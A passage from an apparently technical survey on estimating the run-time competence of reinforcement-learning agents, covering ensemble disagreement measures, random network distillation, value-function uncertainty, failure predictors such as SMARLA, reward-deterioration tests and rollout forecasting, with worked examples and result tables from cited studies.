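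They compared these options on eight standard regression datasets, holding out the middle third of each along one input. They scored detection by AUROC, here the chance that a badly predicted point from the held-out region gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar point (guessing would score 0.5). The plain bootstrapped ensemble averaged 0.734, the ensemble with ordinary priors 0.749, and the best version with cosine priors 0.844. However, competence estimation depends on errors, and the plain ensemble's uncertainty correlated most strongly with error size, averaging 0.30 against 0.18 for each of the other two.

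Priors also cause a problem specific to reinforcement learning. A value network learns from targets that include its own estimate for the next state, and this estimate contains the prior. With β = 1, the trainable part in effect learns from the altered reward

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, p(s',a') - p(s,a)$$

where *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. The added terms have nothing to do with the task, and they can destabilise the value estimate. Diaz-Bone and colleagues' remedy is to let one network learn the task's value from the true reward, while separate networks cancel the prior and pass on whatever remains of it. On a simulated task of swinging up and balancing a pole, this improved both the detection of unfamiliar states and the correlation between uncertainty and value error. On a running task with more dimensions, it did so only with the longer wavelengths.

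Training time and memory grow in proportion to the number of members, unless the members share layers. Rotman and colleagues needed about eight hours to train one agent and four to train one value function, so five agents would take about 40 machine-hours and five value functions about 20. The trained ensembles ran quickly, taking 3 milliseconds per decision with the agents and 4 with the value functions.

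Value ensembles are also easier to add to an existing policy. An engineer can train five value functions from the states, actions and rewards recorded during the policy's training, whereas an ensemble of policies requires training the whole agent again for each new member.

### Three formulas for disagreement

To measure disagreement between policies, Rotman and colleagues average the members' action probabilities and add up each member's distance from the average. The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate:

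$$D_\pi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i \,\|\, \bar\pi\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose five agents reach a junction. Three choose left with probability 0.9, and two choose right with probability 0.9. The average probability of left is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.58. For each agent in the majority, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.58} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.42} \approx 0.252$$

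For each agent in the minority it is about 0.510. The total is 3 × 0.252 + 2 × 0.510, or about 1.78 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If each of the five agents assigned probability 1 to its choice, the total would be 3.37.

Five agents that all choose left with probability 0.58 are indecisive, but their disagreement is zero. Their average distribution is the same as that of the agents in the example, so its entropy, about 0.68, can't be used to distinguish the two groups. Dividing the disagreement by the number of agents gives exactly the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual agents. In the example, this is 0.68 − 0.33, or 0.36 if the entropies aren't rounded first. The subtraction removes the indecision that each agent has on its own.

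Small changes to the calculation can greatly change the measured disagreement. In their video-streaming tests (covered in a later section), Rotman and colleagues first discarded the two outputs furthest from the average. At the junction, this would remove both agents that prefer right and leave three with zero disagreement. Discarding outliers protects against one badly trained member, but it can also hide a real split. The sum also grows with the number of members, so a threshold chosen for five agents does not suit ten.

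For value functions, Rotman and colleagues add up the distances from the average estimate:

$$D_V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big|V_i(s) - \bar V(s)\big|$$

If five value functions estimate the robot's chance of delivering on time at 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, their disagreement, measured as the sum of absolute differences from the mean, is 0.06. For estimates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, it is 1.04. Other researchers use the variance or standard deviation instead. All of these measures depend on the scale of the rewards, as the values themselves do.

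A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. With *K* models and predictions $\hat s'_i$, a natural measure is the average squared distance from their mean:

$$D_M(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big\|\hat s'_i - \bar s'\big\|^2$$

On a dry path, five models might predict that the robot will move 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, which gives a variance of 0.004. On ice, they might predict 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 metres, which gives a variance of 0.16. If the state combines distances with angles and speeds, the engineer has to rescale them first, or the quantity with the largest numbers will dominate the result.

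Dynamics models can also disagree about things that don't affect the task, such as what a screen on the wall will show next. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to measure uncertainty about rewards and values instead. But a dynamics model's prediction can be checked one step later, while a value estimate may not be checkable until the end of the rollout. Later sections cover ensembles of reward models and a test of world-model disagreement with frozen features.

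### When several actions are equally good

At the junction, the left and right corridors might both lead to an on-time delivery 80% of the time. The policies' disagreement is still 1.78 nats, but well-trained value functions all give about 0.8, so their disagreement is close to zero. The policies' disagreement then reflects only which corridor each happened to learn to take during training.

Rotman and colleagues suspect that their policy ensemble worked worse than their value ensemble because each agent had learned a different good policy, so the agents disagreed even under training conditions. A threshold high enough to tolerate this disagreement would also miss real problems. Their value functions avoided this problem because all five evaluated the same agent's policy.

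Eilers, Roza and Roscher (2022), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation with Overlapping Alternative Predictions*, studied the problem in a gridworld, a simulated 10-by-10 board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Each agent trained for a million steps among ten randomly placed obstacles. The researchers then tested the agents with a line of familiar obstacles across the middle and the goal at its end, plus one obstacle of a kind the agents had never seen.

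Their measure uses only the action that each agent prefers, so it works even when the agents' internal values are inaccessible. It counts how many agents choose each action and takes the variance of the counts, which is lower when the agents disagree more. With five agents and four actions, unanimous agreement gives counts of 5, 0, 0 and 0 and a variance of 4.69. A three-to-two split gives a variance of 1.69, and counts of 2, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.19.

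Even without an unfamiliar obstacle, the agents disagreed in two places that were not dangerous. One was along the diagonals leading to the goal, where a horizontal and a vertical step were equally good because the agents could not move diagonally. The other was at the far end of the line of obstacles, where going around the line on either side took equally long.

The remedy is to compare the situation with its closest familiar counterpart. The researchers replaced the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one in the same square, computed the variance again, and subtracted:

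$$\Delta = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{familiar}} - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

If the agents split three to two in both versions, Δ is 0, and the unfamiliar obstacle did not cause the split. If they all choose the same action beside the familiar obstacle but split 2, 1, 1 and 1 across four actions beside the unfamiliar one, Δ is 4.5.

In a follow-up, *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues measured how much this helps. They went through every position of the agent and the unfamiliar obstacle, and set the thresholds so that both versions of the detector had similar false-alarm rates.

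| Detector | Missed hazards per 1,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.61 | – |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3.86 | 11.5% |
| Disagreement minus the familiar counterpart | 2.45 | 11.2% |

The plain ensemble removed about 91% of the misses, and the subtraction removed more than a third of the rest. These figures assume the agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm, so they measure detection rather than collisions in complete rollouts. About one check in nine still produced a false alarm.

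The larger difficulty is finding the familiar counterpart. In the gridworld, the researchers knew which square held the new obstacle and what to replace it with. A robot that could pick out the unfamiliar object in its camera image would already have solved much of the detection problem. If a value function is available, comparing values shows more directly whether a disagreement over actions matters.

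### Spread between members and spread within one prediction

The width of a predicted return distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, while disagreement between members is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty. If member *i* predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of all the predictions pooled together splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{within members}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between members}}$$

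Without discounting, the delivery robot's return is either 1 or 0. At a busy crosswalk, all four members of an ensemble predict a 50% chance of success. The variance within each member is 0.25, and the variance between members is zero. At a door of an unknown colour, two members predict a 100% chance of success and two predict 0%. The variance within each member is then zero, and the variance between members is 0.25.

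The average forecast is 50% and the total variance is 0.25 at both the crosswalk and the door, so one cannot distinguish the two places from those numbers alone. An ensemble of ordinary value functions would disagree at the door but not at the crosswalk, even though half the deliveries fail there. Anyone using the ensemble therefore has to interpret low disagreement together with the forecast. One of the driving studies in a later section combines an ensemble with predicted return distributions to measure both parts of the variance.

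The separation is less clean in practice than in the formula. With few recorded crossings, the members will also disagree about the crosswalk because of chance differences in the data each one sees. In an unfamiliar state, the predicted width is an extrapolation and may be wrong.

### Early tests on value-based agents and on PPO

In 2020, Sedlmeier and colleagues tested value ensembles on agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value. One environment was a gridworld with two rooms joined by two hallways. The agent started on the left and the goal was on the right in training, and these positions shifted step by step during testing until they had swapped sides. The second environment was LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a rocket on a pad. The pad was at the upper left in training and shifted gradually to the lower right during testing.

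The detector raised an alarm when the variance among ten heads exceeded the average for familiar states by more than one standard deviation. The researchers scored it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states the detector catches. The best score in LunarLander was 0.903, achieved with bootstrapped heads and randomized priors when the landing pad was furthest from its training position. A detector that always raises an alarm would score 0.67 if half the states were unfamiliar.

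Scores were lower for smaller changes, partly because every state from a changed environment was labeled unfamiliar, even if the agent had met an identical one in training. More important for competence, the ensemble's uncertainty had a strong inverse relationship with the agent's return.

Bykovets and colleagues got much less encouraging results in 2022 with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, which means it learns only from recent rollouts of the current policy. They used four simulated walking and swimming robots and four Atari games. For the robots, they created unfamiliar states by changing gravity, friction or body dimensions. For the games, they took states from human play at levels the agents had never reached.

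They compared an ensemble of four networks with three less resource-intensive methods that make several predictions with parts of one network. *Dropout* switches off random units on each pass, and *dropconnect* switches off random connections. *Masksembles* uses a small fixed set of patterns for switching units off, and the engineer can choose how much the resulting subnetworks overlap. The table shows averages over all eight environments. It gives reward as a share of an ordinary PPO agent's reward, and AUROC as the chance that an unfamiliar state gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

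| Method | Reward | AUROC, value disagreement | AUROC, policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles | 86% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Dropout | 67% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Dropconnect | 57% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | 19% | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The ensemble barely learned the tasks. Bykovets and colleagues think this is because its members learned from a shared pool of rollouts. Each member collected a quarter of the pool, so most of its training data came from other policies, which conflicts with on-policy training. The settings also came from tuning the ordinary agent, which puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. The ensemble's AUROC is hard to interpret because its policies were poor. It scored 0.97 on one walking robot because a collapsed policy produced hardly any variety in its familiar states.

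Training the members separately did not solve the problem. In four environments, the AUROC of value disagreement fell to between 0.16 and 0.34, so the members usually disagreed more in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones. Each had learned its own policy and visited its own states, and each value function evaluated a different policy. On the swimming robot, single members earned 171 points on average, while the four acting together earned 0.4, because averaging their actions produced incoherent movements. (Each member had only a quarter of the usual experience, which also lowered the results.)

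For an on-policy agent, this evidence favours having one policy act and several value functions evaluate it from the same data, as Rotman and colleagues did for values. Bykovets and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

Two other measures were the entropy of the averaged action probabilities and the highest of those probabilities. Their best AUROCs in the four Atari games were between 0.45 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Policy entropy had done well in the earlier study of procedurally generated environments, so its usefulness evidently depends on the environment and the training method.

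### Getting by with one network

An engineer can also apply dropout to a single network at run time, run each state through it many times and measure the spread of the outputs. This needs only one set of weights, but the results are mixed. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a version that learns its own dropout rates, with 40 or 80 passes per state. Its F1 scores varied widely and did not improve as the environment moved further from training, and its uncertainty showed no clear relationship with return. The researchers suggest that the passes are less diverse than the members of an ensemble.

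*Random network distillation* uses two networks. The target network *g* has random weights that never change. The predictor *u* learns to reproduce the target's output in the training states. The squared difference between them is the signal:

$$\epsilon^2(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u(x) - g(x)\big)^2$$

The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor can match it only on inputs similar to those it was trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar input.

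Random network distillation measures how new the current input is, but competence depends on what happens later. Suppose the robot is in a corridor it has used a thousand times, and its policy is about to take it into a basement it has never entered. The distillation error is low in the corridor and rises only at the basement door. Uncertainty about the *return* should already be high in the corridor, because the delivery depends on how the robot performs in the basement. An engineer can treat each novelty score as a reward and train another value function to predict the total future novelty, but this adds a second learning problem with its own errors.

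*Universal value-function uncertainties*, the method that Zanger and colleagues proposed in 2025, gets the long-run quantity directly. It keeps the random target *g* but changes what the predictor learns. From each recorded step, it computes an artificial reward:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

The next action *a′* comes from the policy under evaluation. The predictor *u* learns the value function for this artificial reward, just as a critic does for the real one. The true value function is *g* itself, because when the discounted artificial rewards are added up along a rollout, each $\gamma g(s',a')$ cancels against the next term and only the starting value is left.

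If the data runs out after *T* steps, the cancellation is incomplete. With a predictable environment and fully converged training, the remaining error is

$$u(s_0,a_0) - g(s_0,a_0) = \gamma^T\,\big[u(s_T,a_T) - g(s_T,a_T)\big]$$

For example, if γ is 0.7 and the error at the basement door is 0.8, the error is 0.56 one step before the door and 0.39 two steps before it. The robot therefore gets a warning while it is still in familiar corridors, and the warning grows as it approaches the unfamiliar area. Random network distillation would ideally give zero at both earlier steps.

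Randomized priors add the negative of this artificial reward to an ensemble's training targets, which disturbs the estimate of the task's value. Here a separate network learns the artificial reward, so the policy and its critic are unaffected.

Zanger and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value functions. Even when *M* is small, a network with *M* pairs of output heads gives an estimate with exactly the same distribution as the variance among *M* + 1 separately trained ensemble members. Real networks have finite width, so the proof does not guarantee a match in practice.

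They tested the match in a gridworld where the agent must open a door of a given colour. The training data came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but systematically failed at some, such as opening doors on the north wall. At the start of each episode, the agent could reject a fixed number of door colours and then had to attempt one of the others. A good uncertainty estimate lets it reject the tasks it would fail. The table gives average returns at three of the six grid sizes.

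| How the agent rejects tasks | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| The same, with an added uncertainty prior | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

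The new method matched the ensemble of 35 at every size, and the small differences at sizes 5 and 10 are within the margin of error. Plain random network distillation did worse than random rejection. Zanger and colleagues expected novelty alone to be insufficient because the data contained most combinations of task and grid. That would explain a score close to random, but not one below it. The large improvement from adding a prior suggests that implementation details also lowered the score.

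A single network that matches an ensemble also shares its weaknesses. If networks of a certain architecture respond to a state as they would to one seen in training, an ensemble of them will agree there, and the equivalence implies that the single network's error will be small too. The test measured decisions made at the start of an episode and did not track uncertainty during a rollout.

An agent that already has a dynamics model and a value function can get a similar signal without training anything new. Filos and colleagues estimate the value of the current state with the value function, then again by simulating one step with the model and applying the value function to the result, then two steps, and so on. If the model and value function are both accurate, all the estimates agree. Suppose the value function gives the corridor a value of 0.8, but simulating five steps ahead leads to a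 state with a value of 0.3. With no reward on the way and no discounting, the model, the value function or both must be wrong. In a gridworld with one square left out of the training data, the inconsistency spread outwards from that square as the simulations grew longer.

Agreement among the estimates does not reliably show that they are correct, because a model and a value function can be consistent with each other and both be wrong. If the model predicts that a locked door will open and the value function reflects the same error, every estimate will be 0.8 until the robot reaches the door.

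## Predicting reward, return and success from the current state

The members of an ensemble can all agree that the delivery has a 50% chance of failing, so their agreement doesn't mean the policy will succeed. To estimate the outcome, an engineer has to train a model to predict it. The model can predict the next reward, the rest of the return, the probability of success or of a safety violation, or the whole rollout.

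### Four things to predict

| Target | Training data | Usual loss | Meaning at run time | Needed to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next reward | Single steps: state, action, reward | Squared error | Average reward for this step | The reward, one step later |
| Remaining return | Whole rollouts, or single steps with the next state | Squared error | Average return from here under this policy | All later rewards, or one reward and the next value |
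| Success or violation | Finished rollouts, each with a label | Cross-entropy | Chance that the rollout succeeds or breaks a rule | The outcome, but no reward |
| Full forecast | Single steps or sequences: states and actions | Error or likelihood of the predicted states | A sample of possible futures | The later states, but no reward |

These models can all make predictions without a reward signal. The last column matters because many deployed machines receive no such signal, so their engineers must check predictions another way.

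The loss determines what the output means. Squared error is smallest when the model outputs the average of the targets, so a return predictor gives the same answer for a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. Cross-entropy scores a predicted probability *p* against a label *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$-\big[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

A prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the delivery succeeds and 2.30 if it fails. The average loss is smallest when the prediction equals the true frequency of success.

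A next-reward predictor helps the delivery robot little, because the correct prediction is 0 at almost every step whether or not the package will arrive. It is more useful in tasks that give informative rewards throughout. A success predictor directly estimates whether the policy will meet the standard, but if the deadline changes, the engineer must relabel the data and train the predictor further. With a full forecast, the engineer can apply the new deadline to the same simulated futures.

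### Learning the return from rollouts or from single steps

*Monte Carlo* training of a return predictor waits for a rollout to end and then uses the return that actually followed each state as its target:

$$L_{MC} = \big(V(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

*Temporal-difference* training needs only one step. It uses the predictor's own estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the return:

$$L_{TD} = \big(V(s_t) - [R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1})]\big)^2$$

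The algorithm holds the part in square brackets fixed while it adjusts $V(s_t)$. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, though the word also refers to resampling data for an ensemble.

Suppose the robot has taken a new corridor once, passed through a familiar junction and delivered on time. With γ = 1, the Monte Carlo target for the corridor is 1. If 600 of 1,000 earlier deliveries through that junction were on time, the temporal-difference target is about 0.6, which is a much better estimate. But if the predictor's value for the junction is wrong, the corridor's target will be wrong too. Monte Carlo targets avoid this problem, but they have more random variation and can't be computed until the rollout ends.

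Temporal-difference training also depends on how the engineer treats rollouts that stop early. If a simulator stops after 100 steps and the algorithm treats that as the end of the task, a robot that might have arrived at step 110 is assigned a future value of zero. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for robots that alternate between practising a task and returning to the start. If the algorithm treats each switch as an ending, the value of one controller comes to depend on what the other does, so the paper's method keeps bootstrapping across the switch. Bootstrapping also makes sense when an alarm interrupts a rollout and a fallback takes over, if the predictor is supposed to estimate what the original policy would have achieved. A missed deadline, however, counts as an ending because the delivery robot can no longer earn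 the reward.

### Why a policy's own critic is a poor judge of it

A critic trained alongside a policy has to estimate values that change as the policy changes. Algorithms that choose the action with the highest estimated value also tend to overestimate that action's value. Suppose four actions are each worth 0.5 and the critic estimates them at 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60. The estimates are correct on average, but the policy picks the action estimated at 0.60, so the critic overestimates the value of the chosen action by 0.1.

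Hans (2014), in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*, measured how much this matters. The thesis studied policies from neural fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a network to a fixed set of recorded steps. To judge a finished policy, Hans discarded the network's values and estimated new ones by *fitted policy evaluation*:

1. Freeze the policy π and take a set of recorded steps, each with a state *s*, action *a*, reward *r* and next state *s′*.
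2. Fit a model to predict *r* from *s* and *a*.
3. Compute a new target for every step, using the action that π would choose in the next state, and fit the model again:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_k\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

4. Repeat the third step until the values settle.

In fitted policy evaluation, the first fit predicts the reward for one step, the second predicts the return over two steps, and so on. Each fit after the first values the next state using the action that π would choose there, so the recorded actions can come from another policy, as long as they include enough of the actions that π takes. Fitted Q-iteration differs only in using the highest-valued action in the next state.

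Hans averaged each policy's estimated value over the recorded starting states and compared this average with the policy's true average reward. One task was balancing a pole, with recorded data from 50 or 100 episodes. The other was "wet-chicken", in which a canoeist tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. The table shows the correlations between estimated value and true performance.

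| Source of the estimate | Pole, 50 episodes | Pole, 100 episodes | Wet-chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network from the policy's training | −0.02 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| New neural network, same data | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| New neural network, different data | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Randomised regression trees, same data | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Randomised regression trees, different data | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

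The network from training was almost useless for telling good policies from bad ones. Evaluating a frozen policy helped in every case, even with the same data and the same kind of network. Regression trees improved the results further, except with the smallest dataset. Hans argues that data that caused an error in one network will probably cause the same error in a similar network, while a different kind of model is less likely to repeat it. Trees did less well at evaluating policies that other trees had produced, so they are not simply better evaluators.

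Hans also considered running fitted policy evaluation many times and using the spread of the results to measure uncertainty, but rejected the idea. Large networks vary more between runs than small ones, so the spread would partly reflect the choice of network.

The best correlation, 0.63, accounts for only about 40% of the variation in performance. The experiments also compared different policies over their starting states, whereas a run-time monitor must compare different states under one policy. The results give a good reason to train a separate evaluator, but they don't show how well it would work during a rollout.

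### Predicting success and safety violations

A success critic replaces the task's reward with a simple test of whether the agent has reached its goal. Patil and colleagues define competence as $\gamma^t$, where *t* is the number of steps the policy needs to reach the goal. If *f*(*s′*) is 1 when the next state is the goal and 0 otherwise, the training target is

$$f(s') + \big(1-f(s')\big)\,\gamma\, Q_F(s',a')$$

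They warn that the score is not a probability. Because it is discounted, a low score can mean that the goal is either far away or unlikely to be reached. They use the score during training, where a high value makes a robot more likely to switch from practising its current goal to the other one, whereas a run-time alarm would respond to a low value. For the delivery robot, setting γ to 1 would make the score a probability of success.

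*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) monitors agents that compute a Q-value, the expected return, for each of a fixed set of actions. It trains a classifier on finished rollouts to learn which patterns of Q-values tend to come before a violation, so even biased Q-values can be useful inputs.

The monitor first divides each Q-value by a bucket size *d* and rounds up. In the driving task *d* was 0.2, so values of 3.05 and 3.15 fall into the same bucket and 3.25 falls into the next. States are grouped into one *abstract state* if their Q-values fall into the same bucket for every action. This reduced 115,730 recorded driving states to 136. The monitor represents a rollout as a list of ones and zeros that shows which abstract states the agent has visited so far. At every step, a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees each trained on a random part of the data,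 uses this list to estimate the probability of a violation.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on three simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and a violation occurs if the cart leaves its track. In Mountain-Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a violation occurs if it crosses the left border. In the highway task, a violation is a collision. The training sets had 2,200 rollouts each for Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car and 4,000 for the highway task, and each set included between 215 and 279 violations. The table shows the results for 1,000 new rollouts per task.

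| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps from alarm to violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 |

On the two simpler tasks, the monitor detected every failure with plenty of time to act. It did much worse on the driving task, where it missed almost a third of the collisions and more than half of its alarms were false. It made 65 errors there (19 misses and 46 false alarms), while a monitor that never raised an alarm would make 59. This comparison treats a false alarm as equal to a missed collision, which few people would accept, but it shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when failures are rare.

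Counting how often the agent visited each abstract state improved the classification late in a drive but increased the number of false alarms to 67. Some collisions may have been hard to predict because they depend on the movements of other cars, which the agent could see only within a certain range.

SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for violation risk reaches 50%. The interval is the forest's average prediction plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where σ is the spread among the *m* trees. Using the upper end instead of the average triggers alarms earlier, but adding trees narrows the interval without adding data about violations. The interval is therefore better treated as an adjustable margin than as a range that contains the true risk 95% of the time.

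The method also needs examples of failure, which are easy to collect in a simulator but can cause serious damage on a road. Failure predictors for large robot policies, covered in a later section, have the same requirement.

### Checking a value prediction one step later

A return prediction is fully checkable only at the end of the rollout, but each step provides a partial check. The *temporal-difference residual* compares the value of the last state with the reward that followed and the value of the new state:

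$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic gave the last state a value of 10, the agent received no reward, and the critic gives the new state a value of 6. With γ = 0.99, the residual is

$$0 + 0.99 \times 6 - 10 = -4.06$$

If the step had matched the critic's average prediction, the new value would have been about 10.1. So either the prospects have become much worse, or the critic's estimate was too high for the old state or is too low for the new one. A single residual isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it may only reflect bad luck, such as a line of cars at the crosswalk.

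Several consecutive residuals are more informative than one. If the next two values are 5 and 3, still with no reward, the next two residuals are −1.05 and −2.03. After discounting, the three residuals add up to −7.09. Because the intermediate values cancel, this sum ($0.99^3 \times 3 - 10$) equals the reward collected so far plus the discounted latest value, minus the original prediction. By the end of a rollout, the discounted residuals add up to the actual return minus the original prediction, so each residual gives part of the final error as soon as it arises.

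With a perfect value function and unchanged conditions, residuals average zero and are uncorrelated from one step to the next. If their standard deviation is 2, the average of 25 residuals has a standard error of 2/√25 = 0.4. An average of −1 would be 2.5 standard errors below zero, which is strong evidence of decline if the engineer checks only once. A learned critic has errors, so the engineer should compare the residuals with those from normal rollouts.

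Residuals do not reveal errors that the critic makes consistently. In the games KataGo lost, its estimates typically stayed high and nearly constant until shortly before the end, so the residuals would have been close to zero for most of each game.

### Detecting decline from a run of rewards

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a statistical test for falling rewards that uses the observed rewards directly, without a critic. Rewards are harder to test than ideal residuals because they are often correlated for hundreds of steps and are much noisier in some parts of an episode than in others.

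The test first needs a record of the trained policy's rewards under normal conditions. From this record, the engineer estimates the average reward at each time step and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the rewards vary and how they vary together. The test then computes a weighted sum of new rewards *x*:

$$S = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$$

Here **1** is a list of ones. If the rewards at different steps are uncorrelated, each weight is one divided by the variance at that step.

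Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated rewards with variances of 1 and 100, and both fall by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the drop is only 0.2 standard deviations. The weights are 1 and 0.01, so the weighted sum falls by 1.01, with a standard deviation of about 1.005. The drop is now about one standard deviation, five times as large relative to the noise. Greenberg and Mannor prove that this test is optimal if rewards follow a normal distribution and decline by the same amount at every step. A second version of the test looks for a decline in only some of the steps.

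To limit false alarms from repeated checks, they built artificial histories by drawing whole episodes at random from the normal record, which preserves the correlations within each episode. They then ran the complete series of tests on each history and chose a threshold that only 5% of the histories crossed.

The experiments used a pendulum, a running robot and a simulated walking person, with records of 3,000 to 10,000 normal episodes. They then changed the physics or increased the penalty for using the motors. The new tests detected every increase in the motor penalty, usually within a few episodes. On the pendulum, a test of the plain average found no decline even when the penalty was tripled. False-alarm rates stayed close to 5%.

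The weighting can also fail. When the pendulum was longer, some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so the new tests gave misleading results. Running the partial-decline test alongside two standard ones was the most reliable approach across all the conditions.

This method works only if rewards can be observed after deployment and the policy stays fixed. It detects a decline from the policy's own past performance, so a policy that was always incompetent does not trigger an alarm. Greenberg and Mannor note that the same test works on any signal that repeats by episode. An engineer could therefore apply it to temporal-difference residuals, but Greenberg and Mannor tested it only on rewards.

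### Forecasting whole rollouts with a learned model

A monitor needs a dynamics model to forecast an entire rollout. Starting from the current state, it gets an action from the policy, samples the next state from the model, and repeats these two steps until the task ends. It simulates many rollouts this way and counts how many meet the standard. If 21 of 25 do, the estimated chance of success is 84%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points from sampling alone. That figure excludes errors in the model, which can accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state.

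In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) predicted whether a simulated robot arm would push a ball to its target within 30 seconds. They trained an ensemble of generative models, which produce varied possible futures, and measured both kinds of uncertainty as entropy in bits.

| Condition | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Forecast chance of success |
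|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable environment | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Random noise in the actions | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| States outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

The models' uncertainty about their own predictions was highest in the unfamiliar states, but the forecast there was more optimistic than in the noisy environment. Someone who saw only the 84.3% forecast would not know that it had little basis. Acharya and colleagues don't report how often the arm actually succeeded, so the table shows that the uncertainties respond to the right conditions, but not whether the forecasts are accurate.

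Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, forecast outcomes for a small simulated aircraft that had 60 seconds to visit up to six targets. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, on 40,000 flights with random actions, using a loss that covered predictions up to ten steps ahead. A planner used this network to choose the aircraft's actions, and the distribution of outcomes came from 25 runs in a flight simulator.

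| Outcome, mean ± standard deviation | Calm | Wind of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% ± 23 | 27% ± 23 |
| Time to first target | 17 s ± 4 | 16 s ± 8 |
| Targets visited | 3 ± 0 | 2.5 ± 1 |

The wind hardly changed the average time to the first target but doubled its spread, because it sometimes carried the aircraft towards a target and sometimes away. The researchers converted each distribution into a confidence score using the outcome ratio from the section on standards. If an operator asked for at least three targets, the aircraft would report very good confidence in calm air and an even chance in the wind. The same 25 runs could also provide confidence scores for four targets or 40% battery without new simulations.

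Conlon and colleagues did not compare these forecasts with a separate set of flights, so their accuracy is unknown. Producing 25 runs took about 47 seconds, most of the length of the mission. That delay is acceptable before take-off, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover while it waits for an updated forecast.

### Repeating the forecast after a surprise

One way to reduce this cost is to repeat the forecast only when the old one looks out of date. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, call their method *event-triggered generalized outcome assessment*. Before departure, the robot simulates the task, reports its confidence and stores the predicted distribution of states for every time step. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction using the *surprise index*, which is the total probability of all outcomes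 less likely than the one it observed:

$$SI(e) = \int_{p(x)<p(e)} p(x)\,dx$$

Suppose the robot predicts no craters with probability 0.60, one with probability 0.30, two with probability 0.07 and three with probability 0.03. If it sees one, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, seeing two craters triggers a new simulation from the current state, but seeing one does not. A robot that monitors several quantities uses the lowest index among them.

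Even a perfect model triggers some unnecessary forecasts, because its index for a continuous quantity falls below 0.05 at about 5% of steps. These false triggers waste computing time but need not stop the robot. A lower threshold saves computation but increases the risk of keeping an outdated forecast.

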